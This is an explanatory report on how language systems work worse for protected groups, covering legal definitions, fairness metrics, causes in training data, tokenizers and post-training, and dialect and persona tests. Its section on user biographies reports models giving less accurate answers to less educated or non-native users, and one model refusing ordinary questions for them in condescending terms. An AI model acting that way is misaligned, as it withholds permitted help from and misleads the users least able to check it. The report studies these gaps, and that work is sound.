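# When language models work worse for protected groups: harms in health care, hiring and law, the evidence for them, and policy responses

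## Language systems, protected groups and the kinds of harm

A language system is any software that processes human language, such as a chatbot, résumé screener, translation program or speech recognizer. Most current ones run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Some of these systems make more mistakes for people of a particular race, sex, age, disability, national origin or language background. Some give different answers in two cases that differ only in a name. Whether a system's output differs between groups and whether the difference harms anyone are separate questions, but an answer to one is often mistaken for an answer to the other.

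Three imagined cases show the range of harms. In the first, a woman who learned English as an adult wakes with a tight chest and a heavy arm. She describes this to a chatbot in short, irregular sentences, and it suggests rest. It would have told her to call an ambulance if she had described the same symptoms in textbook English.

Many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners, according to *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* by Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Burrows warns that these tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. In a hypothetical case, a program scores a man's résumé for a warehouse supervisor job against 400 others and ranks it 52nd. The recruiter opens only the top 30, and the man receives a form letter that gives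 no reason for the rejection.

An asylum seeker writes her statement in Dari, and an official reads a machine translation of it. The software has changed "we" to "I" in one place, so her account conflicts with what she said in an earlier interview. The official cannot read Dari and attributes the conflict to her.

### The person who uses a system and the person it judges

The woman with chest pain uses the chatbot herself and bears the consequences of its bad advice. In the hiring case, the user is the recruiter, and the applicant may not know that a program scored him. The asylum seeker knows that someone translated her words, but she cannot check the English.

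Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call people in the applicant's position indirect stakeholders. They give the example of a patient whose doctor uses a language model to help with clinical notes. The patient never uses the software, but an error in the notes may affect the patient's next treatment. Relatives and insurers can be affected too, and Ziems, Zhao and colleagues concede that listing all indirect stakeholders can seem impossible.

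Harm is more likely to go unnoticed when it falls on people a system judges than when it falls on people who use it. A user who gets a poor answer can sometimes rephrase the question or telephone a clinic instead. Someone whom a system has judged usually sees only the decision. A software company that surveys its customers, the recruiters, will learn what they think of a ranking but nothing about the applicants at the bottom of it.

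### Protected groups and proxies

A protected group is a set of people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. The protected traits vary by country and often by statute.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the central US employment discrimination law, bans discrimination based on race, color, sex, national origin and religion (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The Supreme Court held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* that the ban also covers discrimination based on sexual orientation or gender identity. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that recent changes in EEOC guidance do not change that holding. Separate statutes protect workers aged 40 and over and people with disabilities.

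Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU legislate against discrimination based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer list, which also includes language, social origin, genetic features, political opinion and property. The Charter binds EU institutions, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law. The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 names nine protected characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. The Act defines race to include color, nationality and ethnic or national origins.

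These laws protect traits such as race, sex and age, which everyone has, so a man can claim sex discrimination and a white applicant can claim race discrimination. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Title VII sets the same standard of evidence for majority and minority plaintiffs who allege unequal treatment, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains.

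Neither the American nor the British list of protected traits includes dialect, accent or education. But language systems work with related information, such as spelling, word choice, pronunciation and college names. Each can be a proxy, meaning information that correlates with a protected trait but isn't one itself. Suppose a screener deducts points for a phrase that 60% of one ethnic group use and 5% of another. Members of the first group would lose points twelve times as often, even though the database doesn't record anyone's ethnicity.

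Removing the obvious signals does not solve this. When researchers removed names and gendered pronouns from short biographies, some of the remaining words still acted as proxies for gender. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) starts from that experiment.

Accent is close to a legally protected trait. According to the employment lawyers Paretti and Asghar, a one-page EEOC document of November 2025 includes unfavorable treatment "because of ethnicity or accent" in its definition of national origin discrimination. A proxy may also give an employer information it has good reason to want. Fluent English matters for a job answering calls from English speakers, and a nursing degree matters for nursing. Burrows judges any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires, and each proxy has to be judged separately.

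### Three kinds of harm

Computer scientists classify harms by their effect on people. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring gaps between groups, explains that skewed training data, too few examples of some group and prejudice in society can all produce the same bad result. These causes often act together, and an outsider can seldom tell which is responsible. The guide therefore defines unfairness by harm, whatever the cause or intent, and avoids the word "bias" when it describes what the toolkit does.

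A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one group of users than for another, as when a chatbot misjudges chest pain described in second-language English. These harms go beyond wrong answers. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of the computing literature, also includes the extra work of people who must change how they speak before a voice assistant understands them, and the sense of exclusion that some of them describe.

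An allocational harm occurs when a person loses an opportunity or a resource, such as a job interview or a medical test, because of a system's output. For example, a job applicant suffers one if a program ranks him too low for an interview because of his name. If he missed the interview because stronger candidates applied, he was not discriminated against, but he cannot tell from his rejection letter which happened.

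A system causes representational harm when it portrays a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or leaves it out. A translation program that turns every doctor into "he" and every nurse into "she" stereotypes both men and women. In an example from Fairlearn's guide, a text generator leaves women out by returning nothing when someone asks about female scientists of the 1800s. The guide counts flattering stereotypes as harmful too, because they create expectations of people based on outward characteristics.

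One failure can cause several of these harms. The asylum seeker receives a poor service in the form of a bad translation, and may lose protection because of it. The 2022 review describes the same sequence in hiring, where software that handles some applicants' speech badly in a video application can keep them from getting the job. Speech recognition also makes more errors for some groups of speakers, and Raman, Shen and colleagues point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that a faulty court transcript can enter the official record and affect the outcome of a case.

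Raman and colleagues use the example to separate three levels of analysis. At the model level, researchers compare outputs. At the system level, they study what people and institutions do with those outputs, since a recruiter or a judge may correct an error, ignore it or make it worse. At the societal level, they study the combined effect of many such decisions. Most measurements of language models cover only the first level, so they can show that outputs differ but not how often the difference changes what happens to someone.

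Scholars disagree about how much harm a skewed output does on its own. Peña and colleagues cite an argument that a prejudice encoded in a model is not harmful in itself and that harm depends on how the model is used. On that view, a model that associates women with low-paid work does no harm until someone uses it, for example, to score résumés. Those who consider stereotyped representation harmful in its own right would answer that readers encounter the stereotype whether or not the model is used that way. The disagreement matters less for hiring and medicine, where a lost interview or a missed diagnosis is a harm under either view.

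Treating groups differently is sometimes appropriate. A chatbot responding to a report of abdominal pain should ask a 30-year-old woman whether she might be pregnant, but there is no reason for it to ask a man. Identical output can also cause harm, as when a hospital gives every patient the same page of dense English discharge instructions and only some of them can read it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

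American law has two main theories of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact, and British and EU law have near equivalents in direct and indirect discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. If a screener lowers a résumé's score when only the name changes, from "Emily" to "Lakisha", that suggests disparate treatment. Researchers call this a paired test because they give a system two inputs that are identical except for a sign of group membership and compare the outputs.

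Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a program that marks down every gap in employment will disadvantage women more than men if more women have taken time out to raise children. A paired test that swaps only the names would miss this because both versions of the résumé contain the same gap, so finding it requires results for real groups of applicants.

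The justification for an adverse impact is contested. Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a hiring procedure with an adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it, for instance with data showing that scores predict job performance. Under the same guidelines, if two procedures serve the employer about equally well, the employer should use the one with the smaller adverse impact (EEOC, 2024).

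### Measuring a gap

The simplest measure of a system is the share of cases it gets right, but this can hide poor results for a small group, because the smaller the group, the less its results affect the total. For example, a tool with 1,000 users might answer correctly for 95% of the 900 who belong to a majority group and 75% of the other 100. It would then be correct for 930 users (855 plus 75), or 93%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure even though the error rate was five times as high for the smaller group (25% against 5%).

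The usual measure of speech recognition errors is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Transcripts with the same rate can do different amounts of harm. If a witness says "I never said that" and the transcript reads "I said that", the software has dropped one word in four, a rate of 0.25, reversing the witness's meaning. The rate would also be 0.25 if the software dropped "um" from a four-word sentence, which would harm nobody.

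Screening tools need a different measure because each applicant either passes or fails. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that a system advances or accepts. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 60 of 100 applicants from one group pass and 42 of 100 from another do, the second group's impact ratio is 0.42 divided by 0.60, or 0.70.

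Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so 0.70 would invite scrutiny. The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group; the guidelines leave age and disability to other laws. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how existing requirements on adverse impact may apply to selection tools that use AI. However, according to the federal personnel office, OPM, a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 concluded that the guidelines are unlawful. The EEOC has moved to withdraw them.

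The threshold was a rule of thumb even while agencies applied it. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap as wide as 60 passes against 42 would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times if the tool passed both groups at the same underlying rate. With ten in each group, 6 passes against 4 give a lower ratio, 0.67, but one more pass in the second group would raise it to 0.83. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.8 may still count when the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

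The impact ratio also makes a disparity look small when most people pass. If a tool accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, but the tool rejects the second group five times as often.

### When two measures of fairness conflict

A screener might be considered fair if it passes every group at the same rate. Fairlearn's guide calls this demographic parity, also known as equal selection rates. A screener might instead be considered fair if it makes mistakes equally often for every group, which the guide calls equalized odds. Equal error rates here mean that the pass rate among qualified applicants is the same in every group, and so is the pass rate among unqualified applicants.

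Both sound reasonable, but they conflict when the groups' underlying rates differ. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B can do the job. The table compares a screener that has equal error rates for the two groups with one that raises group B's selection rate to match group A's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| **Equal error rates** | | |
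| Qualified who pass | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Unqualified who pass | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Selection rate | 52% | 31% |
| **Equal selection rates** | | |
| Qualified who pass | 48 of 60 (80%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Unqualified who pass | 4 of 40 (10%) | 22 of 70 (31%) |
| Selection rate | 52% | 52% |

With equal error rates, the impact ratio is 0.60, well under the four-fifths threshold. Equalizing selection rates raises the ratio to 1, but a qualified applicant from group A then has a one-in-five chance of rejection, while a qualified applicant from group B has no chance of rejection.

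Better software would not remove the conflict. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the chance that a qualified applicant passes and *f* the chance that an unqualified one does, the group's selection rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by (*t* − *f*) times the difference in *p*. In the table that is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percentage points. The gap closes only if *p* is equal in both groups or *t* equals *f*. But a screener with *t* equal to *f* is useless, because it passes qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate. A perfect screener, with *t* at 1 and *f* at 0, would select 60% of one group and 30% of the other, a ratio of 0.50, which is worse under the four-fifths rule than the flawed screener's result.

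Calculating error rates requires knowing who is qualified. In practice, that label often comes from people's past ratings, which can be biased. Peña and colleagues use a database of 24,000 synthetic job profiles, each with one score based only on the candidate's competencies and another with gender bias added. A screener that reproduced the biased scores exactly would show no errors for men or women when checked against those scores, yet it would still underrate the women. Equal error rates are therefore only as reliable as the labels used to identify errors. Comparing selection rates can reveal a gap between groups, but not its cause.

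Fairlearn's guide attributes the conflict between fairness measures to different understandings of fairness. It concludes that no mathematical method can settle the conflict, so people have to choose a measure for each situation. The choice is fairly easy for the chatbot that answers patients, because good advice to one person takes nothing from another and there is little reason to aim for anything other than low error rates in every group. It is harder for a recruiter with thirty interviews to give out, because an interview given to one applicant is not available to another, and the recruiter has to decide who bears the mistakes.

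## Why a language model can work worse for some groups

Developers build a language model in stages. They collect text, split it into short pieces called tokens and train the model to predict each next token. In post-training, they use human or automated ratings to shape how the model answers. Any stage can leave one group worse off than another, and the finished system's mistakes rarely show which stage caused them. Researchers have tested some causes by changing one factor and measuring the effect, but the case for others rests on correlation or plausible argument.

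### Training minimizes the average error

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The loss is an average over all the training text, so each group counts in proportion to how much of that text it supplies. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, treat the data as a mixture of groups. If two groups supply shares *α*₁ and *α*₂ of the data, and the model's average losses on their text are *L*₁ and *L*₂, the total loss is

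*L* = *α*₁*L*₁ + *α*₂*L*₂

Suppose the first group supplies 95% of the text and has a loss of 2.0, while the second supplies 5% and has a loss of 3.0. The total loss is 0.95 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 3.0, or 2.05. Lowering the second group's loss to 2.0 would reduce the total to 2.00, but so would lowering the first group's loss by 0.053. Training would also push the model toward a change that lowered the first group's loss by 0.06 and raised the second group's by 1.0, because the total would still fall by 0.057 − 0.050, or 0.007.

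A model can still work well for a small group if the same parameters can serve both groups, because training will then reduce both losses. Problems arise when the groups need different things from the model. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a model that must produce one number for everyone, when the right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other. If the loss is the squared error and 90% of people belong to the first group, the best single answer is −0.8. The first group's loss is then 0.04 and the second group's is 3.24, which is 81 times as high. If the loss is the absolute error, the best answer is −1 whenever the first group is a majority.

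A gap can also grow over time, because people who get bad results may stop using a product and so stop supplying data. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. After 500 rounds of retraining, almost nobody from one group remained. Users in the simulation left in proportion to the errors they encountered, which real users may not do.

Experiments on languages give direct evidence that a group's share of the training data matters. He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, trained more than 100 models on 23 languages from five families and varied each family's share. With the total amount of text held constant, a family's loss followed the formula *L** × *p*^(−*γ*), where *p* is its share of the data and *L** is its loss when it makes up all of it. The exponent *γ* ranged from 0.068 for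 Germanic languages to 0.131 for Indic ones. Cutting a family's share from all of the data to a quarter therefore raises its loss by about 10% for Germanic languages and 20% for Indic ones.

In these experiments, training on one language improved the model's performance on related languages. When He and colleagues split the Indic languages into two sets, the loss on one set fell as the other set's share of the training data rose. The evidence is less encouraging on whether training on standard English improves performance on English dialects in the same way.

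### Which text reaches the model

Most training text comes from the web, where some dialects seldom appear in writing. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 mostly English training collections for African American English, a dialect many Black Americans use. A classifier flagged 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 collection, 0.07% in the widely used C4, 0.007% in the original RedPajama, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational material.

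Even these figures are probably too high. Three annotators who grew up speaking the variety checked a sample of the flagged C4 texts and found its features in only 23% to 45% of them, depending on the classifier's confidence. Many of the texts without those features were lists of search terms and musicians' names. About half of the texts with them seemed unlikely to come from a native speaker, and some were corporate social media posts imitating the style. Roughly 12% of the flagged documents overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, which differ from the way people ask a chatbot medical questions.

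Developers then filter the text they collect. C4 exists in versions with and without a block list of offensive words, so comparing them shows the list's effect. By Deas and colleagues' document counts, the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those flagged as African American English. They also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. Annotators found more offensive and stereotyped text in the unfiltered version, so the block list did remove some of what it was meant to. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, because transcripts of everyday speech are scarce online.

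Their study measured only the training data. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested nine models on the same problems written in standard American English and African American English. All nine had a higher loss on the African American English versions, by 0.56 on average. This means the probability a model gave to the correct next token was typically about 43% lower.

Yang also compared how different texts would change a model's parameters in training. On a scale where 1 means that two texts push the parameters in the same direction, the standard English and dialect versions of the same problem scored 0.35, while two unrelated problems in standard English scored 0.57. A model may therefore apply little of what it learns from standard English to the dialect, even when the meaning is the same. But Yang did not train any models, so could not establish when the disparity arises.

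In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026), researchers continued training models on artificially altered text. Scores on dialects rose by 3.0 points on average, with gains in 43 of 45 comparisons, while scores on the standard varieties rose by 0.79 points. Exposure to varied text therefore affects how well a model handles a dialect, but the experiment did not measure how much of the original gap between dialects and standard varieties came from a lack of such exposure.

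### Splitting words into tokens

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary built from sequences that are frequent in its own training text. It keeps common words whole and breaks rare ones into fragments. In an example from Yang, "building" is one token, but "buildin'" becomes three.

The differences between languages are much larger. In *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison of seven tokenizers, OpenAI's gpt-oss tokenizer averages 1.3 tokens per word for English, 1.5 for French and 1.7 for German. Czech and Polish take between 2.2 and 3.7, and GPT-2, from 2019, needed 7.5 for Hindi. Words carry different amounts of meaning in different languages, so comparing translations of the same text is fairer. Earlier research reviewed in *The African Language Tax* (2026) found that one language can need up to about 15 times as many tokens as another for the same meaning.

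Some of the harm comes directly from needing more tokens for the same text, because companies often charge by the token and a model can process only a limited number at once. If one language needs 15 times as many tokens as another, a 20-page medical file in that language takes up as much of the limit as 300 pages in the other. At per-token prices, it also costs 15 times as much to process as the same file in the other language.

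It is harder to show that splitting words into more tokens also causes wrong answers. In *The Token Tax* (2025), accuracy on African languages was on average 30 percentage points lower than on English across ten models. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 regressions, and 24 of these results were statistically significant. But languages that are rare in training data usually also have more tokens per word, as the paper acknowledges, so the correlation cannot separate the two effects. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tries to separate them across 30 languages. After the researchers controlled for token counts, a language's share of web text still predicted differences in how the model internally represented its role as an assistant. This suggests that the amount of training data matters apart from tokenization, but the researchers measured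 internal activity, not the quality of answers.

For English dialects, tokenization looks like a minor cause. In Yang's comparison, African American English needed only about seven more tokens per 100 words than standard American English, and Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. Yang also made nine models process text one character at a time, which removes differences in how the dialects are split into tokens. The accuracy gap between dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four. These models had learned from ordinary tokens, so the test does not rule out an effect during training.

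In another of Yang's tests, African American English lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random character errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2. Unfamiliar spelling therefore does not fully explain the drop either.

### Post-training and raters' preferences

In a common form of post-training, human raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' judgments become the "human preferences" in the model, as Ziems and colleagues point out, though managers and clients often decide which values the raters apply.

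In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used grammar and spelling rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American English, and tested the models again. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the conversion, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored the refusal higher in standard English but scored the answer that gave out the PIN higher in the dialect version.

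It is less clear whether reward models favor standard English itself. On the converted texts, all 17 models scored the standard version higher. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 texts that people had written in one variety and rewritten in the other. On these, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. Part of the apparent penalty may therefore come from the stilted wording that conversion rules produce. The comparison is imperfect because the human-written texts had no prompt, whereas developers use reward models to score responses to prompts.

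Yang also found mixed results across ten reward models. Eight treated the two varieties differently, but the effects were small, and the models tended to favor standard English on programming problems and African American English on logic and planning. The evidence that reward models judge dialect text less accurately is stronger than the evidence that they consistently give it lower scores. Neither study trained a language model with these scores, so the effect on a finished chatbot is an inference.

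Post-training might also teach a model to adjust its answers to who seems to be asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found that models gave less accurate answers to some users with little formal education or weaker English. They suggest that raters who do not know a subject reward answers that match what they already believe. A model could then learn to give less accurate answers to people who appear less educated. They also suggest that training may discourage a model from answering such users, to avoid misinforming them. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test either.

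### Identity inferred from text

A model can respond to a user's background only if it has some sign of that background, and users give many such signs without meaning to. Yang trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of nine models to tell whether a problem was written in standard or African American English. It was right at least 99% of the time for every model. When the models processed the text character by character, accuracy still ranged from 86% to nearly 100%.

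Names can also signal race to a model. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, recorded the internal activity of a Llama 3 model as it processed names such as DeShawn and Jake. They inserted that activity into a separate prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or color. The model became more likely to answer "race", although the prompts containing the names had not mentioned race.

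These findings show that the information is present, but they do not show that it changes an answer. Two dialect versions of a problem contain different words, so any model that tracks the wording also records the dialect. It may need that record to understand the question. A paired test can show whether a name or spelling changes the answer.

### Stereotypes that direct questions miss

Most current chatbots will reject the idea that one race is more dangerous than another if asked directly. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* introduced an indirect test, in which a model assigns each word in a list to one of two groups. The words fall into two categories, such as negative and positive. The score is the share of words assigned according to stereotype in each category, added together, minus 1. A model that matches the stereotype for 80% of the negative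 words and 70% of the positive ones scores 0.5. A score of 0 means no overall leaning. Models that passed direct tests still showed stereotyped associations on the indirect one.

Post-training can reduce the bias a model shows when asked directly about a group while increasing the bias in the associations it makes itself. Sun and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, so both versions had the same original training data. When they asked directly about links between "black" and negative traits, guilt or weapons, biased responses fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. When they asked the model to do the pairing itself, it paired "black" with the negative option 64.1% of the time before post-training and 91.4% after. Random choice would give 50%.

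Sun and colleagues argue that the post-trained model treats "black" and "white" as colors in this task, so its safeguards against racial bias are not triggered. In a smaller Llama model, replacing the internal activity for those words with activity from a prompt about race lowered the rate of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. If their explanation is right, the result is weaker evidence of prejudice, because pairing "black" with a revolver may partly reflect the color of guns. When the prompts used names, the post-trained model made the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time, below chance. Résumé screeners encounter names, and in hiring experiments the direction of bias has reversed between model generations.

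A 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* examined the intermediate steps that reasoning models work through before answering. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026), an account by one of the researchers, compares the study to the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and images as fast as they can. People are much slower when White people share a category with "Bad" and Black people with "Good". The researchers gave the models a version of this task and counted the steps instead of measuring time. The models took more steps with information that contradicted common stereotypes than with information that fitted them.

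Lai measured this difference because a check of the final answers alone would miss it. But extra steps do not harm anyone by themselves. Stereotyped pairings may be more common in the training text and therefore easier to process, and a model that takes longer over an unexpected pairing can still treat people equally. Longer reasoning may even help. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning reduced stereotyped associations in some cases but not others.

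### Larger and newer models

Better models make fewer mistakes for everyone, but the gaps between groups do not reliably close. The table shows Yang's results on about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, with the models reasoning step by step. The last column is the error rate in African American English divided by the error rate in standard English.

| Model | Correct, standard English | Correct, African American English | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
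|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 | 1.34 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 1.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 | 1.12 |
| Qwen 3 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 1.57 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 1.08 |

In three of the four families, the larger model has the smaller gap in percentage points, but the ratio of error rates improves with size only for Gemma. The larger Qwen model is the most accurate of all the models on standard English, but it makes 57% more errors on the same problems in African American English, compared with 8% more for the smaller Qwen model.

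Newer tokenizers have not removed the difference between dialects. Yang compared seven tokenizers from a seven-year period and found that the difference did not reliably shrink. There are more signs of progress on differences between languages. Several recent tokenizers in *Tokka-Bench* average less than one token per character for Thai or Chinese, and two reasoning models in *The Token Tax*, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1, had smaller gaps between languages on average.

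Making a model larger may not by itself remove the penalty for scarce data. In the experiments by He and colleagues, larger models had a lower loss for every language family, but *γ* stayed the same from 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A family with a quarter of the data therefore had the same percentage increase in loss at every size. Commercial models are far larger than any of these, so the pattern may not hold for them.

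## Tests that change who is asking or how they write

An experimenter can run a paired test on a chatbot by asking a question, then asking it again with a description of the user added, signed with a different name, rewritten in a dialect or translated. If the answers differ consistently, the change caused the difference, unless something else changed with it. Many disputes over these results are about what else changed.

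### Users who describe themselves

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found less accurate answers for some users in an experiment on three prominent models of 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. They placed a short biography of the user before each of 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. All the questions were multiple choice. As a control, the models also answered them with no biography.

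One biography describes a neuroscientist from Boston, and another describes an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes imperfect English. Others describe Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei, from a Russian village, who had little schooling and writes in broken English.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when given no user biography. Accuracy fell furthest for users who were both.

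The models differed more on the science questions. In one comparison, the researchers changed only the education and country in the biographies and kept the wording and hobbies similar. Claude answered 95.6% of the questions correctly with no biography, 94.8% for an educated Iranian, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. GPT-4 stayed between 95% and 97% for everyone. Llama 3 fell from 88.7% with no biography to 66.0% for the less educated Iranian, but it also fell to 67.4% for the educated American, so any biography seems to have lowered its accuracy.

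The researchers also tested the effect of sex by adapting real biographies of doctoral students and changing only the name to make each one male or female. Claude was significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA for the women. For the Iranian student, it scored 75.8% with the man's name and 72.3% with the woman's.

The table shows how often each model declined to choose an answer, across both sets of questions.

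| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Only Claude refused much more often, and only when a user was both foreign and less educated. It declined to tell one such user when ovulation usually occurs, a question it answered for others. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% of its refusals to highly educated users. Asked how to beat inflation, Claude replied in broken English that "in my village" people do not worry about such matters. That reply suggests Claude may have treated the biography as a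 character to play, in which case the reply would be a poor guide to how it treats real users from such backgrounds.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom introduce themselves this way. They had a language model write most of the biographies and warn that such models tend to caricature the people they imitate, which may exaggerate the results. In the main set, the less educated users also write in nonstandard English, so the test cannot separate the effect of education from the effect of writing style.

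Tests of newer models suggest that refusals have become rarer, though not for every model. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), newer model families mostly made fewer wrongful refusals than older ones, but recent versions of Google's Gemma made more. The choice of model affected the refusal rate more than the persona did, although personas linked to some racial, gender and religious groups still changed it. *HealMed* (2026) tested medical questions in nine languages and found that GPT-4o explicitly refused 0.44% of the time and GPT-5.4 0.06%. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, refused more often when a user said he was Black, but not when he wrote in African American English.

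Even when a model refuses less often, its answers can still differ between users. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested models with user profiles like those a chatbot's memory feature stores. Several strong models interpreted the same emotional situations differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for users facing economic or social barriers, although the profile did not change the correct interpretation.

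### Names at the end of an email

A name is a subtler signal than a biography, and one test that used names found almost no difference. In *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had six models play a university librarian answering emails. One email asked for a city's population in 1963 and 1993. Each model wrote about 2,500 replies to senders whose names were meant to signal sex and race.

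The researchers then trained simple programs to guess the sender's group from the words in the reply. If a model treats everyone alike, the programs should do no better than chance, which is 16.7% for six racial and ethnic groups. The only statistically significant accuracy for race was 18.6%, for Llama 3.1 8B. One model showed a minor stereotyped difference between men and women. Human librarians did worse in a 2006 study that Wang and colleagues cite, giving less complete and less courteous answers to emails signed with African American or Arab-sounding names.

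The result is good evidence about tone and vocabulary but little evidence about accuracy, because the guessing programs received only 60 or 120 characteristic words per model. Many names were also weak signals of race. The researchers drew first names without regard to race and could assign a surname to any group that included even a few of its bearers in census data, so a John Wang could occasionally count as Black. A model that ignored such a name might still react to a more distinctive one.

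### Writing the same question in a dialect

Dialect tests don't need to add a biography or signature to a message, because every message is already written in some variety of a language. The difficulty is writing two versions of the message that differ only in dialect.

One method applies grammatical rules automatically. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) does this with a program called Multi-VALUE. The program draws on an atlas in which 84 linguists recorded how common 235 features are in 51 varieties of English. It always inserts a feature that is obligatory in a dialect, but inserts a rare one only 30% of the time.

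This takes little effort and doesn't change the rest of the sentence, but it alters text more for some dialects than for others. The atlas lists 76 features for Appalachian English and 32 for Chicano English. Many of Harvey and colleagues' Chicano English prompts were identical to the originals, while some Appalachian ones changed so much that the researchers had to discard them and try again. The program also doesn't change vocabulary.

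Asking speakers to do the rewriting produces more natural text. For a test called ReDial, speakers of African American English rewrote about 1,200 reasoning problems. But *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) points out that no one would have written these messages unprompted. The paper also cites findings that artificial dialect understates the effect of real dialect. Artificial dialect may also overstate the effect, since fewer of Mire and colleagues' reward models favored standard English on human-written texts than on rule-converted ones.

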